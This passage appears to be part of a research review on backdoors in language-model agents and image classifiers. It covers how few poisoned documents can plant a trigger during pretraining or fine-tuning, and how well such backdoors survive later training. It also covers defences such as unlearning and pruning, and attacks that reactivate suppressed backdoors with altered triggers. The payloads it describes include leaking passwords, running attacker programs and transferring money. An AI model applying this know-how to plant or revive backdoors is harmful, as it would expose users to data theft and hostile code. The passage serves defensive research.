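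Boisvert and colleagues explain that a reward for finishing the task does not penalise a payload that lets the agent finish. This is true, but the trigger never appeared during training, so the agent presumably never produced the payload, and even one that wrecked every task would not have been penalised. To test their explanation, they would have to include the trigger in some training tasks and compare harmless-looking payloads with disruptive ones. They built a disruptive payload, which sent a web agent to the attacker's site and left it completing only 5% of its tasks, but did not put it through reinforcement learning.

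### Backdoors planted during pretraining

All the agents above acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning. An attacker can also plant a backdoor earlier, by publishing text that ends up in the pretraining data. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from the web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this didn't weaken the attack. Similarly, when the researchers mixed poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data of an 8B chatbot, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate.

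Clean data that comes after the poison has more effect. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained 6.9B model, planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or at least 3.5 billion tokens. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly. In another run, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the one before.

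They tried three ways of mixing the poison into the training batches. All three brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%, but the backdoors then weakened at different rates. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 clean steps, so a single number may not be enough to describe how durable a backdoor is. This agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding that backdoors with the same initial ASR can differ greatly in how well they survive later training.

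Clean pretraining also made the backdoor more selective. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this, but the real trigger kept working. Clean training would therefore make the backdoor harder to find for a tester who doesn't know the exact phrase.

Hu and colleagues tracked backdoors from pretraining through to the finished agent. They trained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

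They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The poison was either imitation dialogues that demonstrated the backdoor or ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule connecting trigger and payload. The table gives results for the documents after all three stages of later training.

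| Model | ASR in 32 tries, file path | ASR in 32 tries, rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates are not comparable with those of the coding agents, because Hu and colleagues let the model answer each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any answer contained the payload. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on a single try, then

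1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

gives a p of about 7.9%. If some prompts are easier for the attacker than others, the average chance is higher than that, up to a maximum of 92.7%. For the rare string, the same reasoning puts the average single-try rate between about 0.35% and 10.5%. Counting any success in 32 tries is reasonable for an attacker who can reach many users, but it makes a faint backdoor look more robust.

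ASR was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the dialogue format in which the test presented the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model this format, and ASR rose. With the file path as the trigger, the 4B model's ASR was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Preference training and reinforcement learning therefore removed very little of the backdoor, as in the other two studies of agents.

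Two controls make ordinary mistakes an unlikely explanation for these results. Unpoisoned models never produced the payload, with or without the trigger. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to versions of the test prompts without the trigger.

But the results for the rare string vary a good deal between training runs. The 10.5% is an average over three runs, one of which reached 20.0%, so the other two averaged about 6%. Hu and colleagues also trained single models with less poison. ASR in 32 tries was 0.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The difference is roughly six prompts out of about 1,000, so it does not mean that less poison worked better.

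### Backdoors that later training mostly removed

Some backdoors hardly survived. When Hu and colleagues poisoned the 4B model with imitation dialogues instead of documents that stated the rule, its final ASR was 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string, even with 32 tries per prompt. They suggest that the dialogues teach a habit, which clean dialogues overwrite, while the documents teach a belief that the model can apply in new situations. This is plausible, but the documents were also more varied, with 50 styles compared with 20 for the dialogues.

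Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors they inserted during pretraining did not survive post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that such backdoors survive, which appears to be a mistake. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), where backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests mostly disappeared, but those that made it produce gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Souly and colleagues caution that these experiments used fairly small models and do not settle what would happen in realistic safety training.

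The difference between the two payloads may arise because safety training contains many harmful requests paired with refusals. A harmful request with a trigger closely resembles these examples, so training may teach the model to refuse it too. Nothing in the training data similarly resembles a prompt that ends in a trigger for gibberish. The tests of DeCNIP only partly support this explanation, since safety fine-tuning cut average ASR to between 1% and 3% on three chatbots but left it above 50% on the two Llama models.

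Among the coding agents, backdoor behaviour came closest to being removed when Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B agent further on fresh data, which reduced it to 2%. In a comparison run that continued on the old data, it stayed at 16% throughout the 800 updates they tested. They do not report how well the agent could still program after training on the fresh data, so part of the fall may reflect general damage to its abilities.

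### What could explain the differences

The table compares the main cases. The last column gives single-run results for the first three rows and any success in 32 tries for the others.

| Backdoor | Model size | Planted in | Later training | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comment leaks passwords | 3B, 7B, 30B | Fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7%, 20%, 8% |
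| Innocuous text leaks user data | 3B and 7B | Fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Above 90% (customer service), 100% (web) |
| Innocuous text leaks user data | 7B | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 99.6% |
| File path runs a program, rule stated | 4B | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | 92.7% |
| Rare string runs a program, rule stated | 4B | Pretraining | The same | 10.5% |
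| Rare string runs a program, shown in dialogues | 4B | Pretraining | The same | 0.0% |

Model size does not explain much across studies. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, where every model was trained on the same amount of poisoned data, ASR rose steadily with size. But the backdoor was not visible until after supervised fine-tuning, so the larger models may have learned it better instead of retaining it better. The coding agents show no steady trend. The 7B agent kept more of its backdoor than the 3B agent in the main experiment, but less with the earlier data split. The 30B agent belongs to a newer model family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token, so it is not simply a larger version of the other two. In their survey of fine-tuning attacks, Li and colleagues likewise found that attacks do not become steadily more effective as models grow.

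Hu and colleagues' results depended heavily on the type of trigger, with model size, share of poison and later training held constant. The file path worked almost as well when it was new to the model (92.0% after supervised fine-tuning) as when it had appeared in the poison (92.2%), so the model had learned the general pattern. The rare string worked about equally badly inside a block of text and on its own. However, the string was also irrelevant to the task, whereas the path was part of the user's request, so either the string's rarity or its irrelevance could have weakened it.

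Part of the effect probably arises when the model learns the backdoor, before any clean training. Boisvert and colleagues compared a trigger made of meaningful text with one made of random identifiers, each about 100 tokens long. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack success rate was 98.2% for the meaningful text and 8.4% for the identifiers. A trigger that is hard to learn will also leave a weaker backdoor, and the results of Zhan and colleagues suggest that weaker backdoors erode sooner.

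Souly and colleagues planted the switch from English to German in pretraining on the 6.9B model and in fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chatbot model. They did not compare how well the two backdoors survived later training, so the effect of the stage is unknown. The amount of poison may explain why pretraining backdoors survived in one study and not in another. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, while 0.1% of Hu and colleagues' data is 100 million tokens. At their lowest rate, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 tokens, and the backdoor barely survived there either. The payloads and the wording of the poison also differed between the studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

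The kind of later training has a clearer effect. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the coding agents' backdoors far more than the reinforcement learning that followed, and preference training and reinforcement learning had little effect on the pretraining backdoors. But reinforcement learning always came after fine-tuning or used few tasks, and nobody has compared it with fine-tuning when both change the weights equally. More training on the same data also seems to weaken backdoors by less and less, as it did for the 7B coding agent.

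Clean fine-tuning removed most of the coding agents' backdoors but almost none of the customer service and web agents', and this contrast is the hardest to explain. Half of the examples that planted the coding backdoor contained the trigger, the same rate as for customer service, so the share of poisoned examples is not the reason. Both the coding and the customer service agents received up to 5,000 different clean examples. The web agent kept its backdoor even though its clean data was familiar, so unfamiliar data could explain the customer service result but not the web agent's.

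Different scoring methods may explain some of the gap. Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one chance to issue the command, whereas Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked the data at any point in a task. If an agent encountered the trigger at ten steps and had an independent 20% chance of producing the payload at each, it would leak the data in 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of tasks. Real steps are not independent, and the trigger may not appear ten times, but the same backdoor could have a 20% ASR under the first method and a much higher one under the second.

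## Whether a silenced backdoor has been removed

When a defence brings the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, the attacker's trigger has stopped working, but most of the backdoor may still be in the network. For example, in the toy network, the silent neuron d is 1 when the trigger is present, and the score of the attacker's class is C = 5d − 1. Four changes each reduce ASR to zero, and the table gives their effects on a triggered input of class A.

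| Change to the network | Scores with the trigger | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete d | A = 1, B = 0, C = −1 | A | Nothing that responds to the trigger |
| Reduce the weight from d to C to zero | A = 1, B = 0, C = −1 | A | A working trigger detector |
| Move that weight from C to B | A = 1, B = 5, C = −1 | B | A backdoor with a new payload |
| Lower the constant in C from −1 to −4.5 | A = 1, B = 0, C = 0.5 | A | The whole backdoor, slightly too weak to win |

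Deleting d removes the backdoor, while the other changes only suppress it. After the last change, a trigger 10% stronger raises d to 1.2 and C to 1.5, and the payload returns. The payload also returns with the original trigger if brief retraining raises the constant to −3.9.

An experimenter who has the trigger can test for each kind of suppression:

- To find out whether the model still recognises the trigger, compare its internal activations, or anything it has learned to say about the trigger, on the same inputs with and without it.
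- To find a new payload, record everything the model does on triggered inputs instead of counting only the original payload.
- To find a backdoor that is merely too weak, alter the trigger slightly, or retrain the model briefly on a few poisoned examples.

If the link from trigger to payload is gone, the model should do no worse on these tests than one that never had a backdoor. This comparison is necessary because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples, and small changes to an input can fool a clean network too.

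### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor and unlearn that one instead, hoping the original disappears with it. *Backdoor Collapse* and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* proposed defences of this kind, and Huang and colleagues later studied what happens to the original backdoor at each step.

Their agents were copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, working in simulated office, banking and household software. The triggers were the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone. The payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. Each backdoor also made the agent announce its trigger with a stock phrase such as "Magic location detected!", so that the researchers could score whether the agent recognized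 the trigger separately from whether it carried out the payload. The defender's backdoor always differed from the attacker's in both trigger and payload.

Planting the second backdoor had these effects in 115 runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Original backdoor erased | 56 |
| Original trigger recognised, original payload gone ("rerouted") | 19 |
| Original backdoor partly survived | 10 |
| Original backdoor persisted | 15 |
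| Defender's backdoor failed to take hold | 15 |

The published erasure rate of about 56% covers only the 100 runs in which the defender's backdoor worked. Across all 115 runs, the rate is 49%. Excluding the other 15 is reasonable because a defender can test their own trigger and try again if it doesn't work.

The label "rerouted" is imprecise, because the original trigger produced the defender's payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 runs. The sorting rule also missed some cases, since Huang and colleagues found "erased" runs where the agent no longer announced the original trigger but still responded to it with the defender's payload. They do not give the number, so the count of complete removals is somewhat below 56. In these experiments, the defender's payload came from the same list of harmful actions as the attacker's. A real defender would choose a harmless one, and rerouting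 would then do much less damage.

When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, the original backdoor was always either erased or rerouted. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second backdoor overwrites a link the two share. But triggers of the same type also shared a stock phrase, and in practice an attacker's trigger and a defender's would not. The pattern may depend on that phrase, and an experiment using a different phrase for each trigger would settle whether it does.

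Next, they unlearned the defender's backdoor in 40 of the models. The original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) ended below 5% in 21 of the 22 models where the agent learned to ignore the trigger, and in 14 of the 18 where it learned to announce the trigger and decline the payload. If the two objectives were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 16% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that one is better. The 40 runs also over-represent original backdoors that had not persisted through planting, so results are likely to be worse for a defender facing a backdoor that does persist.

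How well a backdoor resists removal depends partly on which model generated its training examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had been trained on sessions generated by Kimi-K2.5 and still had ASRs of 54% to 77% after the defender's backdoor was planted. They then trained the same triggers and payloads using sessions from Qwen3.7-Max. These new versions also started with ASRs of 100%, but planting the defender's backdoor erased four of the five. Because the sample was small and the original backdoors were chosen for their persistence, some of the improvement could be chance.

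They also compared the weights that changed most when each backdoor was planted. In three runs in which the original backdoor was erased, at most 0.4% of the 1,000 weights it had changed most were also among the 1,000 that the defender's backdoor changed most. Planting the defender's backdoor evidently did not erase the original by rewriting those weights. It may have worked through thousands of smaller changes, or by counteracting the original elsewhere in the network.

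### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

The three models that learned to flag the defender's trigger every time and decline the payload could recognize the trigger without acting on it. However, they were trained to do exactly this, so the result does not show that recognition and execution separate without such training.

The "rerouted" runs are better evidence of that. In nine of them the two triggers were of different types, and the attacker's trigger produced the defender's payload at a median rate of zero. So in at least five runs, the agent usually still announced the attacker's trigger but produced almost none of the attacker's payload and none of the defender's. Nobody had trained it to decline in response to that trigger. This result matches the second row of the toy table, but in a language model. An evaluation that reported only ASR would have counted these runs as successes.

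Huang and colleagues also looked for the original trigger inside a model whose visible behaviour was normal again. They used J-lens, which estimates which words each layer's activations make more likely. The original backdoor responded to an internet address by transferring money. After the defender planted and then unlearned a second backdoor, triggered by a formal tone, the agent handled requests from that address properly. But words associated with the original backdoor were still among the ten most favoured at some intermediate layers.

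This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Before the defence, the same words were also prominent on requests from a harmless address, right up to the final layer, so their presence does not show that the model has detected the trigger. Huang and colleagues also calibrated the lens on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and unlearning data, which could make backdoor vocabulary easier to find. The original method used about 1,000 ordinary texts. The natural check is to compare the repaired model's layers with and without the trigger.

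### Unlearning one of several backdoors

An attacker can plant several backdoors in case one fails. Huang and colleagues trained models with two to four backdoors at once, then planted the defender's backdoor on top. The defender's backdoor erased 28 of the 78 original backdoors (about 36%), compared with 56% when the model had only one original backdoor. Most of the additional backdoors that survived were rerouted or still partly worked. Unlearning the defender's backdoor afterwards brought the original's ASR below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

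They then assumed the defender had found one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned it directly. This cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models: 4 of 6 in models with two backdoors, all 18 in models with three, and 30 of 36 in models with four. The address trigger was the least useful to unlearn. In one model, a French-language backdoor that sends money still worked 100% of the time after unlearning it.

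Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, examined this effect more systematically. They worked with six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, which have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and used eight backdoors in four pairs:

- switching to French or to German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
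- writing in capitals or in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. To unlearn one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model on ordinary web text and inserted that trigger into 1% of the passages without changing what followed. Twenty training steps, or about 200 passages with the trigger, were enough. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results.

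On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German switch or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French switch, while unlearning "Bob" had almost no effect on the French switch. The two fixed sentences were the hardest to remove by unlearning other types of backdoor. Their ASRs stayed close to 100% whichever other type Bouger and colleagues unlearned. Unlearning a fixed sentence did weaken some of the other types. The researchers suggest that repeating a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing the style of a text.

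The Gaperon models acquired their language-switch backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other backdoors later. In the larger of the two models, unlearning one language switch removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor from the later stage. This is encouraging for a defender who can add a backdoor only after the attacker has finished.

To explain why some removals transfer, they measured how far each removal moved the activations of every attention head and MLP layer. For removals i and j, the distance between their effects is

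CASD = Σₗ |Dᵢ(l) − Dⱼ(l)|

where Dᵢ(l) is the average size of the change in component l on inputs that contain a given trigger. As this distance from the trigger's own removal shrank, its ASR fell, with rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 on Gaperon. The correlations probably overstate the case, because they include many successive steps from the same training runs. The measure also ignores direction. Two removals that push a head equally far in opposite ways contribute zero to the distance. A defender cannot compute it for an unknown backdoor anyway, since it requires that backdoor's own removal as a reference.

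The ASR stayed high until the distance passed a critical value, then dropped sharply. Similarly, in the last row of the toy table, C's score can decline steadily while the answer changes all at once. A backdoor with an ASR of zero may therefore be only just past the point where it stops working.

The main reason for caution is that all eight backdoors have the same kind of trigger, three strange words in the middle of a sentence. A model might simply learn to ignore such words, which would disable these backdoors but not one with a different kind of trigger. Bouger and colleagues tested this on one pair by replacing the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French switch then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but unlearning the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French switch. They point out that these two backdoors were not the pair most likely to influence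 each other. Huang and colleagues found transfers among more varied triggers, which makes a purely superficial explanation less likely, though they tested only one model.

### How quickly defended image networks relearn

Brief retraining is the most direct test of whether a backdoor is gone. Min and colleagues used it in 2024 on image networks treated with several defences, including their own, FST. They retrained for five passes, and on CIFAR-10 only one to ten of the 1,000 retraining images, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They kept the number this low because ten images with the BadNets patch were enough to raise a clean network's ASR considerably.

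The table gives the ASR after retraining, averaged over four attacks. The DenseNet column leaves out BadNets, an attack that the pruning method ANP had failed to stop on DenseNet before retraining.

| Treatment before retraining | ResNet-18, 5% poison | ResNet-18, 10% poison | ResNet-50, 5% poison | DenseNet-161, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (never backdoored) | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
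| Unlearning with the real trigger | 2% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| ANP (pruning) | 84% | 90% | 84% | 71% |
| I-BAU (fine-tuning) | 98% | 99% | 58% | 84% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 87% | 78% | 57% | 42% |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 94% | 92% | 80% | 75% |
| BTI-DBF (unlearning with a reconstructed trigger) | 92% | 92% | 90% | 58% |

Before retraining, every defence in the table had an average ASR below 9%. On ResNet-18 with 5% poison, FST had a slightly lower ASR than unlearning with the real trigger, but retraining reversed that order. The low figures for networks that never had a backdoor rule out the possibility that the defended networks learned the attack from scratch from a few poisoned images.

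Unlearning with a reconstructed trigger silenced the real trigger but left a backdoor that was easy to restore, so defenses that rely on trigger search may suppress a backdoor without removing it. Wang and colleagues also cut the real trigger's ASR to 3.7% using an imperfect reconstruction, and they too may have only suppressed the backdoor.

Pruning did not reliably remove more of the backdoor than fine-tuning. ANP had the lowest ASR among the practical defences in the first column, but FT-SAM did better in the other three. In one result that favours pruning, the Blended attack at a 1% poisoning rate regained only 0.8% ASR after ANP, compared with 99.9% after FST. But with the BadNets patch at the same rate, ASR returned to 87% after ANP. Min and colleagues chose ANP's pruning threshold with knowledge of the ASR, so a real defender would probably do no better.

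ANP probably leaves so much of the backdoor because it deletes only as many neurons as it takes to stop the payload. If other neurons still respond to the trigger, a little training can connect them to the attacker's class. Other, more thorough pruning methods might remove more of the backdoor, with some loss of accuracy. In language models, DeCNIP weakens neurons by a factor of ten instead of deleting them, so retraining could in principle strengthen them again.

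Min and colleagues explain the relearning by how far a defence moves the network. They mixed the weights of the backdoored and defended networks in varying proportions:

W(t) = (1 − t) W_backdoored + t W_defended

After unlearning with the real trigger, ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. After the other defences, ASR had risen by more than 20 points when the mixture was closer to half and half. Those defences had stopped at the first solution with a low ASR, which was still close to the backdoored network.

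They used this to design a further defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM). It starts from images with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels, together with clean images. At each step, it moves the current weights W a distance ρ back towards the backdoored ones, to

W + ρ (W_backdoored − W) ÷ ‖W_backdoored − W‖

The method calculates the gradient at that point, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to W. The average attack success rate after retraining was between 3.7% and 5.0% in all four set-ups in the table. On Tiny ImageNet it was 7.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%.

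The method needs a large enough ρ. On the Blended attack, ASR after retraining was 33% with ρ at 0.1 and 3% with ρ at 0.5. Min and colleagues used different values for different attacks, which a defender can't do without identifying the attack. They suggest raising ρ until clean accuracy falls to a chosen minimum, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

### Changed triggers

An attacker often cannot retrain the defended network but can still choose its inputs. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. Across seven attacks and six defences on CIFAR-10, the original triggers had an average attack success rate of 17.0%, and the altered triggers averaged 93.9%.

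Much of that increase has nothing to do with the backdoor. When Zhu, Liang and Wu made the same kind of search on networks that had never had one, it also succeeded often:

| Network and images | ASR, never backdoored | ASR, defended |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |

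Only the difference between the columns can count as evidence of a surviving backdoor. It is 31 points on Tiny ImageNet but 9 on the main CIFAR-10 network. When the attacker could only query the network and see its scores, the difference fell to 3 points on that CIFAR-10 network (59.9% against 57.0%) and to 27 on Tiny ImageNet.

They also looked for the backdoor inside the networks by comparing activations on triggered images before and after the defence, using the neurons that had been most sensitive to the trigger. On their scale, a clean network scores 0 and the undefended one scores 1. Networks repaired with FST scored notably high although their ASR was low. FST replaces the last layer, so it could disconnect the trigger from the payload while earlier layers still detect the trigger. This agrees with Min and colleagues' tests, in which FST networks quickly relearned the backdoor.

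Min and colleagues' own changed trigger is more specific to the backdoor. They trained a generator to add a faint disturbance to triggered images so that a defended network would respond as its retrained copy did. They penalised disturbances that also worked on a network repaired with the real trigger. ASR rose by 66 points on average, while the disturbances had little effect on clean networks. Disturbances made for one defence reached an ASR of 32.1% on networks repaired by other defences. The 32.1% figure better indicates what an attacker could do without a copy of the defended network.

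Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, report that patterns visibly different from the training trigger activate the same backdoor, and that defences which neutralise the training trigger often leave these alternatives working. They estimate the backdoor's direction by comparing the network's internal representations of clean and triggered inputs, then search for patterns that both produce the payload and move the representation along that direction. The second requirement is meant to distinguish a surviving backdoor from the network's ordinary weakness to altered images. The paper also offers a proof that training a backdoor inevitably creates such alternatives. If the proof holds for networks used in practice, unlearning triggers one at a time cannot be enough, and a defence would have to act on the direction the patterns share.
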